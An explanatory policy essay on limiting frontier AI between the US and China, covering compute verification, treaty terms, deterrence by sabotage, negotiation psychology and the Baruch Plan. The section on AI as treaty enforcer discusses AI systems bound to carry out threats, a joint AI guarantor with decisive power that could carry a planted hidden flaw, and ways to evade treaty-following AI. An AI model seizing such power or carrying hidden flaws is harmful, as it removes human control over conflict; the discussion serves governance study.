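- A device at the edge of a data centre could record a coded fingerprint of all traffic going in and out. The owner would later have to show that its declared work matched the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives an outline of such a device, not a finished product.
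- The electric current that a chip draws may show what kind of work it is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), from November, reports measurements on an Nvidia H200, a more recent chip than the H100. A treaty would need the method to work across thousands of chips whose owners might be trying to defeat it.

The secure chips that Aarne and Petrie describe are further away. MIRI cites an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could resist a capable state, and manufacturers would then have to produce them or refit old ones. The two powers could verify a limit on large, declared data centres fairly soon if they accepted each other's inspectors. They could not yet be confident of detecting chips that a determined state had hidden, and even with the best technology they would still have to decide how to respond to a violation.

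### When a limit should end

A government will hesitate to accept a limit if it cannot see a way out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared eight sets of rules from earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None set out conditions for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered how an unhappy member could leave.

An ideal condition would lift the limit as soon as AI was safe enough, but experts disagree about what that means. A fixed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to safety, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Waiting for a period without AI accidents would be risky too, because AI might cause no harm while restricted but still be dangerous once the limit was lifted.

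Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. The notice period is meant for cases where a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, partly because countries have used such rights controversially before. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many of the treaty's members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

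A five-year agreement would be much easier to sign than MIRI's, which could last decades, but five years may not be enough time to learn how to control superintelligence. Like any deal with an expiry date, it would also give each side a reason to grow stronger before talks reopen. If chip factories kept running during the agreement, both countries would have far more computing power when it expired than when it began, and AI could then advance very suddenly. Lifting a limit on training would be safer if the agreement had also slowed the growth in the number of chips.

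### Paying a rival with discoveries

Verification would matter less if the lagging country had its own reason to stay out of the race. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the leader shares discoveries with a laggard that stops its own research.

In each period of the model, each country decides whether to do research, which costs money and may produce a discovery. Each discovery brings profits and might be *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that gives a lasting benefit to the first country to reach it and a lasting loss to the other. Research can also cause accidents that harm both. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a new discovery, it gives an older one to the laggard, so its lead stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the race resumes permanently.

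Both countries can gain from this. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard steadily receives tested technology for free. There are also fewer accidents because only one country is experimenting.

When ordinary AI advances are fairly profitable, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking that it prefers to race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. When ordinary advances bring little profit, a distant laggard gives up even if the leader shares nothing. When they are very profitable, no gap allows a deal.

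Higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing to a quarter of its original level in the same example, cooperation failed at every gap. The laggard had less reason to race, but the leader also had less to fear from a race and would no longer share.

The leader in an AI race has more reason to keep its side of a deal if it compensates its rival with discoveries instead of cash. Suppose the United States is two discoveries ahead and pays China in cash to stop its research. After five more American discoveries, the gap is seven. China can no longer threaten to win, so Washington can stop paying. Chinese leaders can see this coming, so they have reason to race while they still have a chance. If Washington instead shares each new discovery, the gap stays at two. China could then resume the race with the same prospects as on the day it signed,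 and this threat gives Washington a reason to keep sharing.

The deal can hold even without verification. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret but may prefer not to if the breakthrough is many discoveries away or accidents are likely, because secret research costs money and an accident would reveal it. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. This sometimes works, but an unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

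Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Security guarantees from allies also contributed to this restraint, and at least one historian denies that the treaty was ever a trade of technology for a promise not to build weapons. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty makes them less likely to start a weapons programme.

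For AI, the model supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Nobody knows whether an American lead of about seven months is too small, too large or about right. China would also have to keep its laboratories ready to restart, or its threat would fade as its researchers moved to other work. Most importantly, the model ends when the leader makes the breakthrough, which the leader does not share, so the laggard's threat protects it only until then. Sharing discoveries could make the race slower and safer, but it does not settle what the winner does afterwards.

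### Benefits and power

A country that is behind in AI and wants protection after its rival's breakthrough needs something the rival cannot take back. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use the gains from AI in negotiations, distinguishes *benefit-sharing*, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it is, from *power-sharing*, which strengthens the recipient relative to the giver. The gifts that shift power most are often the hardest to withdraw.

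| What the leader gives | Can it take the gift back? | What the other side has if the deal collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments | It can stop paying | The money it has already received |
| Monitored use of a model on the leader's computers | Yes, at once | Nothing |
| A copy of an older model | No | A lasting but dated capability |
| A copy of the best model | No | The leader's own capability as of that day |
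| A veto over new training, written into a treaty | It can ignore the veto | Nothing |
| A veto built into everyone's chips | Only by defeating the lock or making new chips | Some time to react |

If the United States asked China to give up its most advanced AI projects, an offer of cheap access to American models would not be very convincing. A later president could quickly cut off that access, leaving China with neither the models nor the projects. If China already held a copy of the best model, it would not have to guess what a later president would do.

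Power-sharing is dangerous for the giver because it is permanent. If the United States gave China a model and China then broke the deal, the United States could not get the model back. China could remove its safeguards, use it to design weapons or lose it to thieves. Even benefit-sharing carries some risk. America's Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s spread civilian nuclear technology and may have helped some countries towards nuclear weapons. Generous offers could also encourage countries to speed up their AI programmes so that others would offer them benefits to stop.

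The essay suggests three intermediate gifts: models one to three generations old, models built for a single purpose such as medicine, and computing power that can run AI but not train it. Sharing older models fits Stafford and Trager's deal well, because the recipient stays in the race without catching up. But an old model may offer little protection against a much newer one. If AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, any gift the leader could safely give might be too small to protect the recipient.

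A veto built into chips is the most interesting exception because it gives the weaker country control without giving it a weapon. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that accept new rules only if all the main parties have signed them electronically. A country that fell behind would keep its veto until the leader had built enough chips without this restriction, and others would probably notice the leader building them.

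### Growing together under the threat of sabotage

Two powers could also agree to keep building AI as long as neither pulled ahead of the other. Forethought suggests that they grow in proportion and answer small violations with small retaliation. For this to work, each must see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both must care enough about future cooperation. They would also have to agree on which balance to preserve, and it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a deal that locked in the present American advantage in computing power.

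The growth would also have to be slow enough for retaliation to matter. One way to ensure this is for both countries to remain vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences so that neither superpower could attack the other and expect to survive the retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* applies similar reasoning to AI under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run at first, and even by attacking its data centres. Expecting to fail, no state would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors present this as a situation that may soon exist, much as nuclear deterrence did, and say they are not calling for attacks.

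MAIM would need no treaty or goodwill, but its conditions are demanding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each side must know which activities would provoke sabotage and believe that its rival can and would carry it out. Security at AI projects would have to stop terrorists from stealing a model while still letting a rival state watch and disrupt the work. *Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM would deter only leaders who already believe in it, and that it would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find.

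Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks MAIM's threat is not credible, because he doubts that either country could cripple the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he adds that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. His more fundamental objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers avoided war during the Cold War because each could retaliate after being hit, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM rewards striking first, and would lead both countries to watch each other's laboratories for signs that they should attack.

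Mazarr proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. They would also spread out, hide and harden their data centres. The plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one side control. If it arrives suddenly, a promise not to attack would protect whichever side was about to gain control.

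Mazarr's objections are strong against a threat to destroy a whole industry but weaker against cyber sabotage of a few large training runs, which would be cheaper and easier to deny. Still, sabotage that only delays a rival by a few months does not prevent a monopoly, and a state that has suffered it once will protect itself better. Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary failure.

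The two approaches also differ in how easy they make inspection. MIRI wants chips in a few known places, where inspectors can count them and rivals can disable them, while Mazarr wants them scattered and hidden so that no attack can succeed. A government that followed Mazarr's advice would be safer from a first strike but would find it much harder to prove that it was keeping to a limit on training.

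### AI as the enforcer

Forethought describes several ways advanced AI could itself enforce a treaty. Each country could put AI in charge of retaliation, so that a rival could not hope that country's leaders would back down. The Soviet Union built a crude version called Dead Hand to launch its missiles even if its leaders were dead, but an AI could match its response to the size of the violation. Countries could also bind themselves by installing AI systems that would damage their own assets if they broke the treaty, a more flexible form of the automatic penalties discussed earlier.

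A milder idea is to build AI that refuses to help its owner break a treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) examines a proposal by Maas and Olasunkanmi for "treaty-following AI", which would follow its owner's orders but check before each action whether a named treaty allowed it. The proposal assumes that an AI can work out what the treaty requires and will act on its conclusion. A government that wanted to cheat could also split a forbidden project into tasks that each looked legal.

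For any of these systems to work, a rival must believe that it would behave as promised in a crisis that has never happened. Tests cannot cover every situation, and Patell and Guest note that some experts expect AI to remain vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead it. China would also need proof that the system it had inspected was the one in use, as it would with a sovereignty clause in a model specification. Showing Chinese inspectors enough to prove this might teach them how to deceive the system, which is the dilemma Coe and Vaynman describe.

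Binding commitments can also be used for extortion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI agents could lock their owners into threats as easily as promises, with no way to back down if something went wrong. If two governments each installed an AI system that had to carry out its threats, a false alarm might start a war that neither wanted. Enforcing an agreement only by withholding benefits is therefore much safer than enforcing it by attacking.

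Forethought's most ambitious suggestion is that the United States and China jointly build a guarantor, with AI commanding a force strong enough to punish either country. Human leaders of such a force would be tempting targets for bribery and threats. An AI designed by both countries might resist these, and Forethought thinks its motives could in principle be easy to verify, though present methods give little reason to expect this. A guarantor strong enough to defeat both powers would hold a decisive strategic advantage, so if its design had a hidden flaw, they could lose everything the treaty was meant to protect. Joint development, as in the shared laboratory Goldstein and Salib propose, would let each country examine the work but also give each a chance to plant such a flaw.

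The two powers could start with an unarmed AI inspector. It would examine a data centre's records, report only whether the owner had kept to the limit, and then delete what it had seen. Both powers would have to be sure that it neither leaked secrets nor overlooked violations. If they lost confidence in it, they could switch it off and send human inspectors instead.

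## Why a good offer may be refused: suspicion, sacred values and legitimacy

Inspectors and tamper-proof chips can make cheating harder, but each government must first agree to the terms, and it may reject terms that would leave it better off. During the Cold War, the American congressman Floyd Spence argued that the Soviet Union would accept a treaty limiting nuclear weapons only if it served Soviet interests, and that such a treaty could not serve American interests. This reasoning would lead a government to reject any treaty its rival was willing to sign, even one that would benefit both.

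### Thinking less of an offer because a rival made it

*Reactive devaluation* is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In an early experiment, the psychologist Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 percent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) reported that people also think less of a proposal once the other side has offered it than they did before.

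Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, found the same tendency with real peace plans. In their first study, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli plan less favourably when they believed that Palestinians had written it. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Arabs and Jewish "hawks", but not Jewish "doves", also thought that a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. If an American president negotiated a deal with China, the opposing party might react as the hawks did.

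The third study examined whether people understand the same terms differently depending on who proposes them. This could easily happen with AI. American officials might take "regular inspection of large data centres" to mean a few scheduled visits if Washington had suggested it, but a licence to spy if Beijing had.

Some of this suspicion is reasonable, because a rival drafts proposals to suit itself. Suppose American officials cannot tell whether a complicated limit on chips would help or harm their country, and give each a 50 percent chance. They think Beijing would be twice as likely to propose the limit if it harmed the United States as if it helped. Once Beijing proposes it, they should lower the chance that it helps to one in three. If they lower it to one in ten, the drop below one in three is bias. Careful study of the terms should remove most of the reasonable suspicion, because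 officials who know what a limit would do learn little from knowing who suggested it.

Experiments with peace plans do not clearly separate the two explanations, because few participants could work out all of a plan's consequences. But psychologists have also found that negotiators devalue offers whose terms are clear and offers from people who are not their opponents, which a rival's self-interest cannot explain.

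A rival's support for a deal does not always make people suspicious of it. In the spring of 2006, interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a peace plan that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated, and asked each person to imagine a particular set of poll results on Israeli and Palestinian support for it. Israelis who imagined that most Palestinians supported the plan did not think it any worse for Israel. When the two peoples' support was equally high, equally low or unknown, 55 percent said they would vote for the plan, compared with 46 percent when one people supported it more than the other. They seem to have thought that a balanced deal was more likely to last. The difference in votes is statistically weak, but the reasoning is sound, since a rival that likes a deal has more reason to keep it.

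Support for an offer may depend on whether people think both sides can gain. Maoz and McCauley, in *Psychological correlates of support for compromise*, surveyed 550 Israeli Jews in 2002 and found more opposition to compromise among those who believed that any improvement for Palestinians must come at Israel's expense. Many American policymakers describe the AI race in similarly zero-sum terms. A neutral author might help, since participants in Stillinger's experiment received a proposal almost as well when it was attributed to policy analysts as when it was attributed to Reagan. For example, scientists from several countries could draft a limit on AI training before either government endorsed it.

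### How leaders read a rival's intentions

In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, said he would rather have those men on guard duty than making atomic bombs. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that leaders commonly fit new evidence to the image they already have of another state. If they think it is hostile, they take an aggressive act as confirmation and a friendly one as weakness or a trick. Jervis saw some sense in this, because scientists also doubt a single odd result that contradicts a well-supported theory, but leaders who reason this way may never be persuaded by any amount of evidence.

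An American offer to slow down AI could be received the same way. Chinese officials who were sure of American hostility might conclude that American laboratories had run into technical trouble, or that Washington wanted to preserve its lead. If China slowed down first, American officials might attribute the slowdown to their own export controls.

Costly signals are supposed to solve this problem, because an insincere government would not send them. The theory assumes that every observer can recognise the cost. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested this assumption in two survey experiments with members of the American public, using the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds were those who had needed the least reassurance. Costly signals therefore divided Americans further.

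Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found that Americans in a representative sample took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of friendlier signals. One Chinese cyberattack might therefore undo the effect of several concessions.

Washington could try to reassure Chinese moderates first, but a signal that convinced only them might not sway the people who would order an attack. Measures that limit what the United States can do, such as placing its chips in another country, depend less on what Chinese hawks think of American motives, though the hawks would still have to believe the limits were real.

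### Values that people refuse to sell

A *sacred value* is something people will not trade for material benefits, however large. Most of the bargains considered so far rest on the assumption that a big enough payment can make up for any concession. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested that assumption on 601 Israeli settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

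All the participants opposed the compromises in the experiments, but some went further and rejected them no matter how much their people would gain. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees. The researchers then gave each person, at random, a hypothetical peace deal on its own, the same deal with a material benefit, or the same deal with a symbolic concession by the other side. Three of the six deals were as follows:

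| Group | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
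| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |

Adding money to the deal reduced opposition among participants who were not absolutists, as a bargaining model would predict, but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among absolutist students, and intense support for a violent response by about three quarters among absolutist settlers.

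The symbolic concessions added nothing material. The settlers' deal, for example, already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so the Palestinians were giving up only the claim. Participants did not think these concessions made the deal more likely to succeed, but they seem to have cared that the other side had also given up something it held sacred. The concessions made participants less angry and softened their opposition to the deal, but did not end it.

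Acknowledging a rival's suffering may have a similar effect. In three field experiments reported in *Looking Backward to Move Forward*, Hameiri and Nadler led Israeli Jews or Palestinians to believe that the other side acknowledged their people's suffering. Participants became more willing to make concessions.

**People can treat a technology as sacred too.** Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, surveyed 1,997 Iranians online. In the first of two experiments, 14 percent said that Iran should not give up nuclear energy however great the benefits. The researchers presented a deal in which Iran and Israel would both surrender their nuclear energy programmes to the United Nations, and added $40 billion in aid for Iran for some participants and a threat of further sanctions for others. Among the 14 percent, these additions reduced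 approval and increased the public anger they expected.

The result held after the researchers controlled for how misleading people thought the deal was, so reactive devaluation alone does not explain it. They found no such backlash over nuclear weapons, but only 75 participants in that experiment (13 percent) called the weapons programme sacred, so it could have missed a modest effect. But participants in general also linked energy more strongly than weapons to national value and to being treated with respect.

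The Iranian government had spent years describing nuclear energy as an inalienable right, and the people who held it sacred tended to feel closer to the regime. The anthropologist Scott Atran observes in a Library of Social Science article (2018) that secular issues tend to become sacred during long conflicts. A dispute over AI could therefore start as an ordinary bargain and become harder to settle with money the longer it lasted.

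### Which AI issues might be sacred

These experiments were not about AI, so any list of sacred AI issues is conjecture. For China's leaders, the most likely sacred issues are the Communist Party's rule and national sovereignty. In November 2024 Xi Jinping told President Biden that China's political system and its right to development were among four red lines that the United States must not challenge. If Washington offered advanced chips in return for China allowing AI tutors that could criticise the party, Beijing would probably treat the offer as an insult, and would be more insulted if Washington offered more chips.

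The "right to development" resembles Iran's claim to nuclear energy. After years of American export controls on chips, a demand that China stop improving its AI might seem like another attempt to keep the country down. A limit on superintelligence alone would be less likely to provoke that reaction than one that also affected hospitals and factories.

Free speech is probably the closest American equivalent. An offer of Chinese investment in return for American models that avoided criticising Beijing would outrage many people who would accept a compromise on tariffs. Human control over AI may be sacred to some people in both countries. If so, a deal would be easier, because neither government would have to offer the other concessions to protect something both refused to give up.

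Leaders also call things non-negotiable to get a better deal. Some psychologists describe many such commitments as "pseudosacred", since people find ways to compromise when they would lose enough by holding firm. Experiments by Ginges and colleagues suggest that the difference shows in whether a larger payment makes people more interested or more angry. Testing this during real talks would be risky, so governments would do better to ask through unofficial contacts first.

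The two powers could also avoid bargaining over these values. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory, for example, would let each country adapt the shared model to its own politics. A symbolic concession might help where a payment would not. Washington could formally renounce the aim of permanent supremacy in AI, and Beijing could acknowledge that other societies are entitled to AI that criticises governments, including its own. These statements would be painful to make but would not require either country to give up computing power. The experiments suggest that polite phrases about mutual respect would achieve much less.

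### Who appears to have lost

People also care which side gave way. In *Concessions for Concession's Sake*, Assouline and Trager (2021) presented a representative sample of Jewish Israelis with a peace settlement and described it as a negotiating defeat for either Israel or the Palestinians. The description strongly affected approval, but only among people whom the researchers had first made indignant by reminding them of Palestinian leaders who celebrated attacks on Israeli civilians. These people wanted the Palestinians to make concessions even if Israel gained nothing from them.

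*Topology of a Gordian Knot*, a preliminary draft by Assouline and Trager (2015), reports a companion experiment with Palestinians. The proposed settlement divided Jerusalem and included shared sovereignty over the Haram al-Sharif, the holy site that Jews call the Temple Mount. Forty-eight percent of participants approved when the researchers said that Palestinian leaders had forced Israel to accept shared sovereignty, but only 24 percent did when the researchers described the same arrangement as a Palestinian concession. Much of the difference seems to have come from how fair people thought the settlement was.

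Support from two senior religious figures raised approval from 24 to 36 percent. A better outcome, with full Palestinian sovereignty over the site, made no significant difference. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that participants had overlooked that detail in a long description, so the result is weak evidence that the terms don't matter. The sample was also unusual, because only 384 of the 1,054 people interviewers approached answered the questions and showed they had listened to the description. Some people became angry at being asked about the conflict at all.

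Humiliation may be part of the explanation. In other studies, Palestinians who felt more humiliated by peace deals were less likely to support them, and support rose when symbolic Israeli compromises reduced this feeling. But those who felt more humiliated by the Israeli occupation were also less likely to support suicide attacks. A humiliated rival may therefore reject a deal even if it doesn't want to fight, which in AI would probably mean continuing to race.

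Favourable framing is hard to use, because a description that pleases one public will often offend the other. The US government could not keep telling Americans that it had forced China to stop while the Chinese government told its citizens that it had restrained the United States, because each government reads the other's newspapers. Both could more easily describe a deal as a joint victory over a shared danger, such as AI that escapes human control.

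### Consent at home

Leaders must persuade both the rival and their own side to accept a deal. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game, in which governments bargain with each other and each also bargains with the people at home whose support it needs. A deal must fall within both countries' "win-sets", the agreements that enough people at home would accept.

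Suppose the two governments are dividing a fixed amount of computing power. The American president would accept a share of 50 percent or more, and China's leader would accept 35 percent or more, so they could agree on any American share from 50 to 65 percent. If the US Senate insists on at least 60 percent, the range shrinks to between 60 and 65 percent. That helps the president bargain, because the president can truthfully say that the Senate won't accept less. But if China's armed forces also insist on at least 45 percent for China, the American share cannot exceed 55 percent and no deal is possible, although the two leaders could have reached one alone.

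A US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so a minority can block it. Presidents can avoid the vote by making a less formal agreement, but a successor can abandon that more easily. President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. An AI deal made without a Senate vote would give Beijing more reason to fear that a later president would abandon it.

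China's leaders face no such vote, but they still need support from the party and the armed forces, and they have encouraged a nationalism that could make concessions look weak. Authoritarian leaders can also cite public opinion as a reason or an excuse for refusing an offer, as the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat did when he rejected proposals to divide Jerusalem.

Respected figures could make a compromise easier to accept, as the two clerics did in Assouline and Trager's experiment. For an AI deal, such figures might be generals or well-known scientists. But the most influential people may be the least free to use their influence. In 2014 Sheikh Yassin al-Ajlouni argued publicly that Jews should have a right to pray on the Temple Mount. He soon withdrew the argument, and Jordanian authorities then reportedly arrested him.

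### A demand to accept second place

*Legitimacy* is the belief that a proposal, and those who make it, have a right to be accepted, apart from the benefits it offers. People often judge this by how the parties reached an agreement. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Players often refuse low offers, but they are more willing to accept the same offers from a computer or a disinterested third party. According to Assouline and Trager's draft, the best-replicated finding in research on fair procedures is that people think an outcome is fairer if they had a say in it, even if they could only comment.

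A government could therefore reject a limit on AI that was clearly in its interest. In an example with invented numbers, a shared limit on training runs is worth 45 to China and continuing the race is worth 30. China also loses something if it appears to accept American superiority.

| How Washington makes the offer | Value of the terms | Cost of appearing to accept second place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
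| It drafts the limit alone and tells China to sign | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| It adds a payment, which Chinese critics call a bribe | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| The two governments draft the limit together and announce it as equals | 45 | 5 | 40 |

Only the last offer is better than racing, although the limit is the same in every offer. An American negotiator who looked only at the second column might conclude that China was irrational or secretly determined to win.

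The third column may reflect more than vanity. A government that publicly accepts second place may lose authority at home and influence over other countries, and its rival may demand more next time. Soviet leaders had similar fears about the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

Forethought's American-led coalition for building AGI would have this problem. China might be richer and safer inside it than in a race it expected to lose, but joining would mean accepting American control in writing. MIRI's proposed agreement treats the two powers as equals, so the difficulty is on the American side, where critics could say the country had given up a lead in exchange for only equality. Terms that make signing easier for the weaker power may make it harder for the stronger one.

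The leading power can grant some forms of equality without giving up much. The two governments could take turns hosting the talks, publish one jointly written text, and apply every inspection rule to both countries, even if their computing power is unequal. But if one side could still do as it liked after signing, the other would soon see that the equality was only ceremonial.

Countries outside the talks may resist for the same reasons. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it recognises five nuclear powers and forbids everyone else to join them. India later built nuclear weapons. A limit on AI that Washington and Beijing wrote alone would invite the same complaint, and other countries might feel free to host forbidden data centres. Giving them a formal chance to comment would be an easy first step, but they would probably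 also want some influence over who gets access to the best models.

### From Jerusalem to AI

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary people judging hypothetical deals in one conflict, in which Israelis and Palestinians are arguing over homes and holy places after decades of killing. The United States and China have no comparable history over AI, so sacred values are probably weaker between them. Reactive devaluation might be as strong or stronger, because few people can judge a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for themselves, and they can more easily judge it by who proposed it.

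Officials may also think differently from the public. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 effects from experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Only 19, or about 12 percent, differed clearly between the two groups. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the main result but found that most of the experiments had no clear effect on either group, which would make the groups look alike even if they think differently.

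Guntermann and Lenz found that, of the 28 effects that were clear among the public, 43 percent differed between the public and elites. That figure may be too high, because choosing effects that were large in one group makes a gap with the other more likely. Even so, we should not assume that a Chinese or American negotiator would react like a settler or a student in a survey. Negotiators have months to study the terms and advisers to explain them, which should make them less likely to devalue an offer simply because a rival made it. But they may also have built careers on distrusting the other side.

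The results probably apply most directly to consent at home, where public opinion matters even if officials are calm. Negotiators on both sides could understand a limit on AI training, trust the inspectors and want to sign, and still lose the agreement once politicians in either country began calling it a surrender.

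## Earlier offers between rivals: atomic energy, missile defence and nuclear limits

Rival powers have made sweeping offers to each other before, and many of their private records are now public. American offers to give up or share a powerful technology failed in 1946 and 1986. Soviet concessions in 1987 and 1988 slowly persuaded the West. In 2018 a new American president abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran even though inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

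### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place atomic energy under international control. Its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the new 12-member UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and only the authority could do research on atomic explosives.

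Most of the design came from a report that consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department in March. They thought inspection alone would not be enough. If only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any country running one would obviously be breaking the rules. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so no country would be far behind if the arrangement collapsed. This was an early form of power-sharing, since each country would keep something useful even if the others broke their word.

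The order of the steps was less reassuring. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control and punishment was working. Surveying the world's uranium, however, would be one of the authority's earliest tasks. Baruch also wanted to stop any great power from using its UN veto to escape punishment, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate.

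Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examine these negotiations for lessons about AI. They call the order of the steps a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where Soviet uranium was and then abandon the process, having given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, President Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Inspectors might also find targets for an American attack. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a Soviet adviser, expected that any international authority would really be American.

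Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that bans without inspection had failed before. According to a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal*, he pointed out that thirty countries had signed a ban on gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet all the major powers had still built up large stocks.

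Under either plan, one side had to give up its main advantage before it could know whether the other would follow. But Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered far less. Wallace argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by declaring war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise. Wallace's argument also applies to the vetoes that MIRI's proposed AI agreement would give the United States and China.

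The two sides moved closer on inspection. In an exchange of cables in November 1946, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested to Stalin that they propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed, according to the historian David Holloway in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By the time the commission voted on 30 December, the only major disagreement left in its report was the veto over punishment, according to Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Ten countries voted for the report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan never took effect because the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council.

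Accounts differ on whether the American offer was sincere. Truman thought it was. His *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* called the ten-country vote for the plan a tribute to its fairness, although most of those countries were friendly to the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's later study, *The Baruch Plan*, describes it as an "early, serious attempt" at control, while at least one historian has called it a propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe fall in between. They think Oppenheimer and his colleagues believed in their design, but that Baruch preferred no deal to a compromise and that by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Because people with different motives had supported the same offer, Moscow could not have judged American intentions from the text alone.

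A more generous offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway doubts that Stalin considered an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The order of the steps gave Moscow a good reason to refuse, but Stalin's determination to get the bomb seems to have been decisive.

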